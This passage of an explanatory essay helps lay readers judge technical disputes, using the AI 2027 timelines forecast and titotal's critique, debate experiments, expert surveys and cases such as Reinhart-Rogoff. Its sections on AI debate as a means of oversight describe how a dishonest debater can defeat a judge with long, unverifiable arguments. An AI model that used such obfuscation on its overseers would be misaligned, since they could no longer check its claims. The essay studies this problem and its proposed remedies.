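| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Stories the judge has not read | 19 | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | Stories the judge has not read | from the same 19 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judge has not read | 21 | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Contested claims about COVID-19 | 68 | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
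| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | 507 over five versions | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

For the last two studies, the "no help" column gives the judges' accuracy before they heard any arguments.

The single adviser is easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. Few real authors are that unreliable. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with one unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided. So the comparison with no help is more useful to a reader than the comparison with a single adviser.

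These accuracies give a rough idea of how far to trust your impression of who won an argument. If judges make mistakes equally often in both directions, an accuracy of 84% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5 (0.84/0.16), 70% to 2.3, and 58% to 1.4. At a ratio of 1.4, a reader who began undecided should be only about 58% confident in the apparent winner.

### How far the tasks resemble a dispute about a model

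The largest gains came from the story questions, where the answer is in a text and a single quotation can settle it. A quotation can also settle some claims about a model, such as titotal's withdrawn charge that the AI 2027 write-up left out certain dates. But one of the main disagreements was whether longer tasks get progressively easier for AI systems, and no document contains the answer to that.

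The experiments differ from public disputes in other ways. Each question had two possible answers, one of them right, whereas both sides of a dispute about a forecast can be wrong. The debaters were evenly matched, and the transcripts were far shorter than titotal's critique. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words, and Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions did not require many steps of reasoning and were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar.

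This suggests that a lay reader judging a modelling dispute will be less than 84% accurate. 58% and 70% are probably better guides, and even those come from questions with a known answer.

### Arguments too long for anyone to check

A debater can defend a false answer with a long argument in which every step looks plausible. The AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after experiments with human debaters. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step fails. Questioning the first debater doesn't help, because that debater may not know either. A better opponent or a more careful judge may not solve the problem.

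Prime numbers provide an example. A computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime, meaning that smaller numbers divide it, without finding any of those divisors. Suppose a debater claims that such a number is prime, and splits this into a million smaller claims of the form "there is no divisor in this range". The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding a false one could take longer than anyone has. A judge who checks a few ranges will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

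Many correct arguments are long, so judges can't avoid the problem by rejecting every long argument. Honest forecasters can also create the problem by accident. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that they all hold is about 37% (0.99^100). A critic could then reasonably doubt the conclusion without finding an objection to any single step.

Titotal similarly found a symptom of a bug in the AI 2027 model's research speed-up, but not its cause. So a critic who shows that a model gives an absurd result has provided evidence against it, even without finding the mistake.

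Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed an answer in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One AI system, the prover, breaks the disputed claim into smaller ones. A second system, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

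The estimator never has to find the flaw. In the prime number example, it can give each range a tiny chance of containing a divisor and still maintain that the number is not prime. To win, the prover would have to show that one of these estimates is wrong, which it can't do without knowing where the divisors are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The argument with 100 steps is unstable, because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that all the steps hold from 37% to 90%. The method works only if a true answer has at least one stable argument, and it isn't clear how often this is true of real questions.

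The method also relies on the human judging the final, simple claims correctly. Carro and colleagues cite later theoretical work by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, who showed that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

The people in a public dispute won't follow this procedure, but a reader can use part of it by asking each side how likely each main step is to hold and looking for the steps where their estimates differ most. If an author is nearly certain of the conclusion but gives only 90% to each of ten steps that must all hold, those estimates are inconsistent, because ten such steps would all hold only about 35% of the time.

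### Cues that mislead

Mathematics can make work look better to people who can't judge the mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) showed summaries of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology, to 200 people with postgraduate degrees. He added a sentence to one of the summaries containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. People tended to rate the research more highly when the summary included this sentence. Eriksson did not find the effect among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

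A lay reader of an AI forecast, or of a critique of one, is in the same position as the people who were fooled. An equation may make a rebuttal look stronger even if it is irrelevant to the point. You can check for this by asking what the rebuttal would lose without the equation. Titotal's formula for the shrinking doublings passes this test because one of his objections depends on it.

Confidence is another poor guide. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, reported two experiments on how people judge testimony. People generally find confident witnesses more believable. But when a witness was found to be wrong, they lost more credibility if they had been confident about that point. After an error, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a more confident one.

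This reaction is sensible, but it only works if people find out about the errors. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found that people gave confident advisers who were wrong low credibility ratings when they could see how accurate the advisers had been. When that information was missing or cost money, people followed confident advisers whether or not they were accurate. They were also less interested in buying the information when the adviser was more confident. Readers of a technical dispute are usually in this situation, because checking takes a lot of work and a confident tone makes it seem unnecessary.

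When one of an author's confident claims fails, it makes sense to discount only the others that rest on the same kind of judgement. Titotal's confident mistake about the missing dates is a reason to double-check his other accusations about what the authors told their readers. It is little reason to doubt his calculation of the research speed-up, which anyone with the code could repeat.

A reader's own confidence after following a debate is somewhat more informative. In Khan and colleagues' main debate format, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. But Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95% confident were right in only 88% of debates. If you feel almost certain about a dispute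 you can't check, you are probably too confident.

### What lay people can judge for themselves

Lay people have some ability to judge research they could not have done. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether each of 27 well-known findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. The participants were right 59% of the time when they read only a description of the finding, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

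Those accuracies correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.4 and 2, similar to the lower figures from the debate experiments. The accuracies may not carry over to AI forecasts, because everyone has some experience of the human behavior that social science studies, but nobody has seen AI systems take over a research laboratory.

The increase from 59% to 67% is more relevant, because people did better when someone told them how strong the evidence was. In a dispute about a model, a lay reader can ask a specialist for the same information, such as how many data points support a growth rate and how much the rate would change if one were wrong.

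### A procedure for reading an exchange

The following procedure uses what a lay reader can see in an exchange without relying on tone or fluency.

1. Read the critique, the reply and any later corrections before deciding who is right.
2. List the critic's points, one line each, and note how much each would change the headline result, if either side says.
3. Mark each point as answered, conceded or ignored. An answer has to deal with the point itself, so a remark about the critic's tone or about how hard forecasting is doesn't count.
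4. Do the same for the author's objections to the critique.
5. Give the most weight to specific concessions that hurt the side making them.

A specific concession is strong evidence that the critic is right on that point, because people rarely admit to errors they haven't made. If you guess that authors would concede a particular mistake 60% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not, the concession has a likelihood ratio of 12. That makes it much stronger evidence than your impression of who argued better. A general admission, such as "our model is imperfect", is almost no evidence, because authors write that whether or not the critic is right. People may also concede minor points to seem fair, so a concession settles only the point it concerns.

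An author's silence is harder to interpret. An author may ignore a point because it is unanswerable, because it is silly, or because there are too many others to answer. A critic can exploit this by raising more objections than anyone has time for. A reader should therefore care about an ignored point only if it would change the main result, and should then get it checked rather than count it as a win for the critic.

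Applying the procedure to the AI 2027 exchange gives a different result from counting how many points were answered. The authors conceded six of titotal's ten main points at least in large part, argued against three, and did not properly answer the one about the research speed-up. That unanswered point had the largest measured effect on the forecast the authors preferred, while most of the concessions were about descriptions or had little effect on the dates.

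The most informative concession came after the reply appeared, when Lifland withdrew his claim that the critique would not significantly change the overall median. The concession was specific and concerned the headline result, and he had little reason to make it unless he had changed his mind.

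## Credentials, interests and critics from outside the field

A lay reader who still can't tell whose arguments are better after following an exchange will naturally look at who the participants are. In the AI 2027 dispute, the authors had forecasting experience, while their critic, titotal, was a physicist who said he was no expert on AI. Whether this difference favours the authors depends on the skill needed to judge each claim.

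### Anderson's criteria

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposed criteria for judging scientific testimony that anyone with a high school education and access to the web could apply. She was concerned with public policy that rests on science most voters cannot check. Under her criteria, readers judge whether a person is in a position to know, honestly reports what they believe, and responds to opposing evidence and arguments.

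Anderson ranks expertise in eight levels. Lay people are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree and then scientists with doctorates in other fields. Next come scientists from outside the field with "collateral expertise", such as a statistician judging another field's use of statistics. Above them are scientists trained in the field, those who regularly publish in it, those whose findings other experts build on, and the field's leaders. The weight a reader should give a person's judgment rises especially steeply over the top three levels.

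To judge honesty, Anderson uses much the same warning signs as Grundmann, such as fraud and cherry-picked evidence. To judge responsiveness, she marks people down if they withhold data for no good reason, go to the press before making their case to other experts, or repeat a claim without answering a public refutation. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the first person repeats the claim. You can see that this is no answer without knowing anything about fossils. But this test would not catch a false reply that had the form of an answer, such as a claim that two of the animals were reptiles.

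Anderson applies her criteria to climate change, where they work well. She cites a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. She advises lay people to suspend judgement when experts have not reached a consensus, as is the case with most AI forecasts. Both sides of the AI 2027 dispute published online without peer review, which counts equally against both. Both did fairly well on responsiveness, since the forecasters shared their code and conceded errors, and titotal corrected an accusation.

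### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that Anderson's ranking doesn't separate. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently about that work with the people who do it, which someone can acquire by spending years with them. Collins studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades. He could not have done their research, but when he once answered technical questions about their subject, most of a panel of these physicists could not tell his answers from a specialist's.

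A lay reader will find it hard to tell fluency in the field's vocabulary from the ability to check technical work. A journalist or policy analyst who has interviewed AI researchers for years may use every term correctly and report accurately what researchers think, but still not notice a line of code that does something different from its description. Someone else may misuse the vocabulary but handle the equations well, so misused terms are weak evidence that a critic's mathematics is wrong.

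The best evidence that someone can do technical work is that they have done it before. When a critic makes a claim about a model, you can look for code they have written, models they have built that other people use, or a calculation detailed enough for others to repeat. Titotal, for example, reran the AI 2027 model and reported the resulting dates, which takes more than knowing the vocabulary.

### Epistemic trespassing

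*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) gives a reason to distrust outsiders. Epistemic trespassers are people who judge matters outside their field of expertise. Ballantyne thinks that interdisciplinary research has made this very common, and that recognising it should make us more modest. A reliable judgement takes both the relevant evidence and the skill to assess it, and someone from another field can lack either without realising. Experts may be especially likely to overlook what they lack, because success in their own field has taught them to trust their judgement.

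Watson (2022) reads Ballantyne as holding that trespassing is usually, though not always, bad. One reason for the exceptions is that many questions belong to several fields. Forecasting when AI will automate AI research, for example, draws on machine learning, statistics and the economics of innovation, so nearly everyone who gives a date is trespassing somewhere. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who defines the boundaries of expertise. If insiders set them, they can dismiss critics for being outsiders. This is a serious problem when the insiders all lack the same skill, because anyone able to notice their mistake will probably be an outsider.

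Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers with relevant skills and evidence can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they must also know how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking specialists' opinions, and the shape of their debates, very seriously. A lay reader can look for signs of this, such as Titotal mostly declining to judge the gap sizes in the AI 2027 model. An outsider who is equally confident about every part of a model deserves more suspicion.

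### The critical positivity ratio

In 2005 the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the business consultant Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish if their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish otherwise. By April 2013, other scholars had cited their paper 322 times. According to The Week's *This is what happens when you blow a celebrated theory wide open*, Nick Brown came across the claim in 2011 on a part-time psychology course. Brown, who had a degree in computer science and had spent most of his career in IT, doubted that any such universal number could exist.

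Brown found two co-authors: Alan Sokal, who worked in physics and mathematics, and Harris Friedman, a psychologist. In their 2013 paper, *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, they traced the numbers to the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of how heat makes a fluid circulate, which Losada had applied to conversations in business meetings. To use such equations properly, a modeller has to define quantities that change smoothly over time, show that they evolve without significant outside influence or randomness, and justify the choice of equations. Brown and colleagues found that Losada had done almost none of this.

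A reader needs very little mathematics to follow some of their objections. Two of the three quantities in the Lorenz equations take both positive and negative values. If Losada's versions were ratios of one kind of remark to another, they could never be negative. If they were differences, their size would depend on whether he counted remarks per minute or per hour, but the size of the quantities in the equations does not depend on such a choice.

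The famous number also depended on arbitrary choices. The equations contain constants called σ and b, and the fluid's behaviour changes when a third quantity, r, passes a critical value:

r = σ(σ + b + 3) / (σ − b − 1)

Losada used σ = 10 and b = 8/3, which an earlier researcher had chosen only to illustrate how the fluid behaves. These values give r = 24.74. Losada's method of turning this into a ratio of emotions amounts to subtracting 17, which comes from another chosen constant, and dividing by b, which gives 2.9013. The same steps would give about 2.2 if b were 2 and about 3.2 if b were 3, so the four decimal places carry no information about human emotions.

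Fredrickson and Losada formally withdrew the model in 2013, but Fredrickson maintained that the possibility of tipping points deserved further tests. Brown, Sokal and Friedman replied in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* (2014). Using the published averages for the students in the 2005 paper, they estimated that about 36% of those who were not flourishing had ratios above 2.9013. Under the theory, almost none should have. They accepted that flourishing students had higher ratios on average, so their refutation leaves open the more modest idea that positive emotions and flourishing are associated.

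Anderson's ranking placed Fredrickson as a leader in her field and Brown near the bottom, so a reader who used it for the topic as a whole would have sided with Fredrickson. But the disputed claim was about differential equations, on which Sokal was the specialist and most psychologists were lay readers. Brown and colleagues made the same point when they advised their readers to have a mathematician or physicist friend check the argument.

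### Reinhart and Rogoff

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply when a country's public debt exceeds 90% of its annual output. They calculated that average growth in 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009 was −0.1% a year above that level and about 3% just below it. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the work to support austerity.

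Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's results and failed. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) quotes the first reaction of Robert Pollin, one of Herndon's professors: "OK he's a student; he's got to be wrong". Pollin pushed Herndon for about a month before accepting that he was right. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent their working spreadsheet on request, and Herndon, Pollin and their colleague Michael Ash used it to find out why the results could not be reproduced.

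Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, put the correct average growth rate at 2.2%. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet formula had left out the first five countries alphabetically. They had also excluded some early years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and had given every country equal weight regardless of how many years its debt was above 90% of GDP. Herndon and colleagues calculated how much each of these affected the average.

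| What the calculation includes | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |

A small copying error accounts for the remaining 0.1 points. The excluded years and equal weights had such a large combined effect because the exclusions left New Zealand with only one year above 90%, in which its economy shrank by 7.6%. The equal weights then made that year count as much as the United Kingdom's 19 years. The spreadsheet error, which anyone can understand, had a much smaller effect.

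In *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, the two economists admitted the spreadsheet error but denied that it significantly affected their central message. They published a correction in May 2013, in which they thanked their critics. They kept their weighting, and Herndon and colleagues acknowledged one possible argument for it, which is that successive years in the same country are not independent evidence, so 19 years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one. The corrected average growth for countries with debts above 90% is still lower than the 3.2% for countries with debts between 60% and 90%. The critique removed the collapse in growth at 90% but did not settle how debt and growth are related.

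All three critics were economists, so Herndon, a student, was an outsider only in status. Checking his claim that a spreadsheet had left out Belgium took no advanced mathematics, and his being a student was very poor evidence about whether the claim was true.

### Outsiders who were wrong

One example that Noahpinion takes from Ballantyne is Linus Pauling, a chemist who won two Nobel prizes. Pauling challenged medical opinion by recommending large doses of vitamin C. In 1976 he and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that terminal cancer patients who took it lived much longer than earlier patients at the same hospital, but the two groups could have differed in other ways. Later trials at the Mayo Clinic randomly assigned patients to vitamin C or a placebo and found no benefit. Pauling objected to how the doctors ran the trials, but never persuaded most cancer specialists. The dispute was about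 how to compare groups of patients fairly, and a Nobel prize in chemistry is not evidence that someone knows how to do that.

People remember cases like Brown's because he won. Suppose outsiders publish 1,000 critiques and 50 are right. If people remember half of the right ones but only 1% of the wrong ones, they will remember about 25 successes and 10 failures. Outsiders would then appear to be right about 70% of the time, when they were right only 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the true ones, but people probably do remember successful critiques more often than failed ones. They remember the failures of a few famous critics, such as Pauling, but forget most of the others.

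Correct critiques can go unnoticed too. After Brown and colleagues published their first paper, Andrés Navas told them that he had published a very similar but briefer criticism of Losada's work in 2011, in French, on a mathematics website. Fredrickson and Losada did not withdraw their model until 2013. So if nobody in a field has responded to an outsider, that is only weak evidence that the outsider is wrong.

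### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Someone can spend a career building AI systems without studying whether those systems might cause a catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

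Field asked them how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. The table shows their familiarity with the safety terms.

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
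| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Since 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it. A reader can catch this mistake by comparing the abstract with the results.

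In one survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate these risks. Respondents who knew the safety literature tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity with that concept accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

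Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research rather than disagreement with its premises. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. He had participants read for five minutes, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This is a weak test, but the result does not support his explanation.

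The comparison between professions is even weaker. Safety researchers gave scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and one of the averages Field reports for them is 1.86. If the group had ten or fewer people, it must have had exactly seven (13/7 = 1.857), and his other averages for the group also fit seven. Most of these researchers came from one fellowship programme, so we can't learn much from their answers about safety researchers in general.

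Even a much larger survey of this kind would not show whom to believe. The questions measured whether people recognised terms and thought they understood them, which is at best a sign of interactional expertise. A person who knows what instrumental convergence means can still be wrong about whether trained AI systems will show it, and the person who knows most about how training shapes a system's behaviour may never have heard the term. The safety researchers in the survey were also slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms, so each group is likely to include people who are lay readers of some of the other's claims.

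### Interests

Almost everyone in a dispute about AI risk has something to gain from a particular answer. AI companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, because they sell products and raise money from investors. They may also want to play down dangers that could lead to regulation. Safety organisations depend on donors who take the risks seriously. Writers need an audience, and both alarming forecasts and scornful rebuttals attract one. A critic who keeps returning to one theme, such as the overconfidence of AI forecasters, will find it awkward to report that a particular forecast was sound.

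People with an interest in a claim are more likely to make it, whether or not it is true. Suppose a company announces that its AI will soon automate most of its research. You might guess that it would say so 90% of the time if this were true and 60% if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An observer with nothing to gain might say the same thing 60% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, a ratio of 6. The observer's statement is therefore much stronger evidence, even though the company knows more.

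These ratios apply to testimony, which is a claim you accept because of who makes it. If the company also publishes its data and calculations, a specialist can check them, and the result doesn't depend on who paid for the work. Pollin, for example, had a political stake in the Reinhart and Rogoff dispute, and in an article for LSE he described their paper as "an important intellectual bulwark in support of austerity policies". His politics may explain why he wanted to examine the paper so closely, but the spreadsheet left out Belgium regardless of his motives.

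The sponsor of Field's survey also has an interest in its result. The fellowship that paid for the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample supports work on AI safety, so the conclusion that sceptics don't know the safety literature suits the fellowship. The mistake in the abstract, which exaggerates how little the experts know, suits it too. This is a reason to check the percentages, but not to reject the ones that are correct.

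Bias does the most harm in choices that readers can't check, such as what value to guess for a parameter or which errors to report. If a model has five mistakes that make its predicted date too early and five that make it too late, a critic who reports only the first five may be right about each of them and still mislead readers about the date. You can allow for this by asking whether the critic also looked for mistakes in the other direction.

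### Matching the credential to the claim

All of this suggests first deciding what skill it takes to judge a claim, then asking who has shown that skill. The table applies this rule to some of the claims in the AI 2027 dispute.

| Claim | Skill it calls for | Credential that adds little |
|---|---|---|
| The write-up describes something the code does not do | Reading code | A senior position at an AI company |
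| Another curve fits the same data equally well | Curve fitting | Knowledge of AI safety |
| Longer tasks get progressively easier for AI systems | Machine learning | A doctorate in physics |
| AI help will greatly speed up AI research | Experience of AI research and of what holds it up | Skill with differential equations |
| The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is 25% | Forecasting judgement | Any of the above on its own |

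A physicist's word counts for more on curve fitting than on research automation. When titotal says that two curves are almost indistinguishable on the data, he is making a judgement of the kind computational physicists make in their work. He has no special authority on how much AI will speed up research. A researcher at an AI company knows far more about what slows the work down, but may also own shares in the company, so it is worth asking for measurements as well as an opinion.

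## What endorsements by third parties are worth

Third parties often vouch for one side of a dispute, and lay readers rely on them because their opinions are short and their names are familiar. An endorsement may support a policy (governments should prepare for rapid AI progress), a conclusion (AI could take over coding by 2027) or a calculation. Only someone who has reworked the equations or the code can vouch for a calculation, and few endorsers have done that.

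The worth of an endorsement depends on what the endorser endorsed, whether they checked it, and whether they would have spoken up if it had been wrong. If they would have praised the work whether it was right or wrong, their praise should not change your mind about whether it is right.

### Endorsements of AI 2027

On its front page, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) mentions feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of technical experts. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page says "hundreds" of people reviewed the text and thanks about 80 of them by name. Titotal noted that some of these people saw only parts of it. A commenter replied that one reviewer, Gary Marcus, had received the full draft with the background research, and that it would be more accurate to say some reviewers *read* only parts.

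Being on this list doesn't mean that someone agrees with the scenario. Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, later published his objections in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. Each passage of the scenario seemed less likely to him than the one before, and he seriously doubted that AI agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. Some people on the list weren't outsiders. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the timelines forecast, and Tolga Bilge supplied forecasts for it through FutureSearch.

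The long list is good evidence that the authors asked for criticism widely, including from people likely to disagree, but poor evidence that the code is correct. The coding error in the research speed-up formula went uncorrected through the review and then for about eight months in public. If 200 reviewers each had a 2% chance of finding that error and getting it fixed, the chance that it would remain after all 200 reviews would be about 2% (0.98^200). Most reviewers therefore probably had a chance well below 2%, presumably because they were reading the story and not the code. The authors offered $100 to anyone who found an error, which makes it a little more likely that a reader who noticed one would report it, but doesn't ensure that anyone looked for errors.

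The front page also carries a recommendation from Yoshua Bengio, described there as the world's most-cited computer scientist. He highly recommends reading the scenario because "this type of content can help notice important questions", and he adds that nobody has a crystal ball. This endorses reading AI 2027, but Bengio does not endorse a date or mention the timelines model. He could have written the same sentences knowing about the coding error, so his recommendation has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on whether the calculation is sound. It is better evidence that a leading researcher considers very rapid AI progress worth thinking about.

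### Endorsements of the critique

The economist Tyler Cowen called titotal's critique "new and excellent" in *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He quoted a passage and a list of seven problems, called the authors' reply "not very good", and took the episode as vindication of his long-standing demand for peer review and formal modelling of AI risk.

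Cowen mentions no check of his own. All seven problems he quotes concern the time horizon method, which AI 2027's forecasters did not prefer. He also had little time, since *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) came out on 19 June and his post appeared the same month. Another blogger, dynomight, declined in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse* to give a technical opinion on either side because producing one worth caring about would take at least a couple of weeks. Cowen may work faster than that, but a reader has no reason to think he reran anything.

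Cowen would probably have welcomed any serious-looking critique of a prominent AI forecast, since he had argued for years that the field needed more scrutiny. His praise is therefore evidence that an intelligent economist found the critique persuasive, but it is little evidence about whether the calculations are right. The episode only partly supports his claim of vindication. AI 2027 already had a formal model, so the episode hardly shows that formal modelling was missing, but outside scrutiny did find mistakes the authors had missed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Cowen's conclusion absurd, answered that titotal's critique *was* the peer review and that the system had worked. One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before that review happened. That is a fair point in Cowen's favour, although a journal's reviewers might not have read the code.

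Mowshowitz is a more informative endorser, partly because he sympathizes with the other side. The AI 2027 website names him as a reviewer, and he thinks the most likely future looks very much like the scenario. Yet he agreed with titotal that shrinking release delays point to slower growth and that nearly all of the model's parameters should be uncertain, and he wrote that the objection to the research speed-up "seems technically correct". He thought the authors should look first at titotal's point that progress in the model accelerates for two separate reasons: AI helps with research, and longer tasks get easier. People don't often volunteer points against a view they hold, so each of these concessions is worth more than general praise from someone who already disliked the forecast.

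Mowshowitz also says openly that he "won't check" the mathematics titotal uses to turn the shrinking doublings into an equation for a curve, so his article is no evidence about that derivation. This hardly matters here, because the core of the derivation is the geometric series from the section on arithmetic, which a reader can check with a calculator. But a reader who knew only that Mowshowitz had gone through the critique at length might have assumed that he had checked everything.

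His overall verdict was that the criticisms change only the dates and leave the fundamental findings standing. That verdict rests on his own view of where AI is heading, so you can accept his concessions about the model without accepting the verdict.

When Mowshowitz wrote, readers' votes had given the critique a score of 273 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, and 213 on the Effective Altruism Forum. The second figure later rose to 286. He had never scored as high with any post on either site. Some of the comments give an idea of what the votes meant. One commenter wished they could do mathematics like titotal. Another found the critique illuminating but didn't understand some of the modelling objections after a cursory read. A third, who called it excellent, said they had given feedback on a draft. The scores show that many readers found the post worth their time,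 and they probably reflect its clarity and effort as much as its accuracy.

As Dynomight remembers it, people generally cheered AI 2027 when it came out, then booed it when the critique appeared. If many of the same people approved of both documents, their approval depended mostly on which long, careful-looking document had come out last.

### Followers

Goldman's point about an expert who would follow another either way applies to any number of supporters. He imagines a guru with followers who believe whatever he believes. What counts for each follower is the likelihood ratio

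P(follower agrees, given that the guru asserts a true claim) / P(follower agrees, given that the guru asserts a false claim)

Followers who believe whatever a guru says are as likely to accept the guru's false claims as the true ones. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so even a thousand such followers add no evidence. For a follower's agreement to count, Goldman requires only that the follower be somewhat more likely to agree when the guru is right, not that they work everything out alone. A follower who accepts 90% of the guru's true claims and 60% of the false ones has a ratio of 1.5, so their agreement adds some evidence.

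David Coady replies that followers have usually chosen whom to follow. Someone who can't judge a claim may still be fairly good at telling which of two people to trust, and then their choice is evidence about the expert even if they accept everything the expert says afterwards. Suppose people pick the better of two experts only 55% of the time. If ten people choose separately and all pick the same expert, the likelihood ratio in that expert's favor is (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7. This argument seems right, but it depends heavily on people choosing separately. If nine of the ten copied the first person, only the first choice counts as evidence, and the ratio is about 1.2.

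Jennifer Lackey raises a different objection in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). She doubts that real people who rely on others resemble the guru's followers. People who take a belief from someone else normally watch for signs that the source is unreliable, and would give up the belief if they found any. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence and thinks it means that the number of people who agree can matter even when they share a source.

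Goldman and his two critics disagree mainly about how often followers have a ratio above 1. For a dispute about a model, Goldman's pessimism seems the better starting point, because followers can catch only the problems they are able to recognize. Followers of AI 2027 could have noticed if its authors were evasive or abusive, but few could have noticed the coding error in the speed-up formula.

### How much correlated sources add

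When people average numerical estimates, such as forecasts of when an automated coder will arrive, each forecaster's error can be divided into two parts. One part is shared with the other forecasters, perhaps because they all started from METR's data, and the other is that forecaster's own. Averaging more forecasts reduces the individual errors, since some are too high and others too low, but leaves the shared error as large as before.

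Let the variance of each forecaster's error, which measures its typical size squared, be 1, and let *r* be the portion that comes from the shared part. This *r* is also the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The average of *n* forecasts then has an error variance of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. If the forecasters were independent, the variance would be 1/*n*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

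effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Number of sources | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent sources in a group never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors, however large the group is. In a group of ten with a correlation of 0.5, adding an eleventh member raises the effective number from 1.82 to 1.83, whereas adding one equally accurate forecaster who shares none of the group's errors raises it to 2.82. A reader who has already heard from ten people at AI companies would usually learn more from one competent person with different data than from another hundred of their colleagues.

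The formula assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate and equally correlated, and nobody knows the true *r* for opinions about AI. You can still roughly estimate it by asking whether the sources use the same data, work together, read the same few authors or learned of the question from one another. The formula is also meant for averages of numerical estimates, so it gives only a sense of scale when applied to signatures on a letter.

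### Who gets quoted

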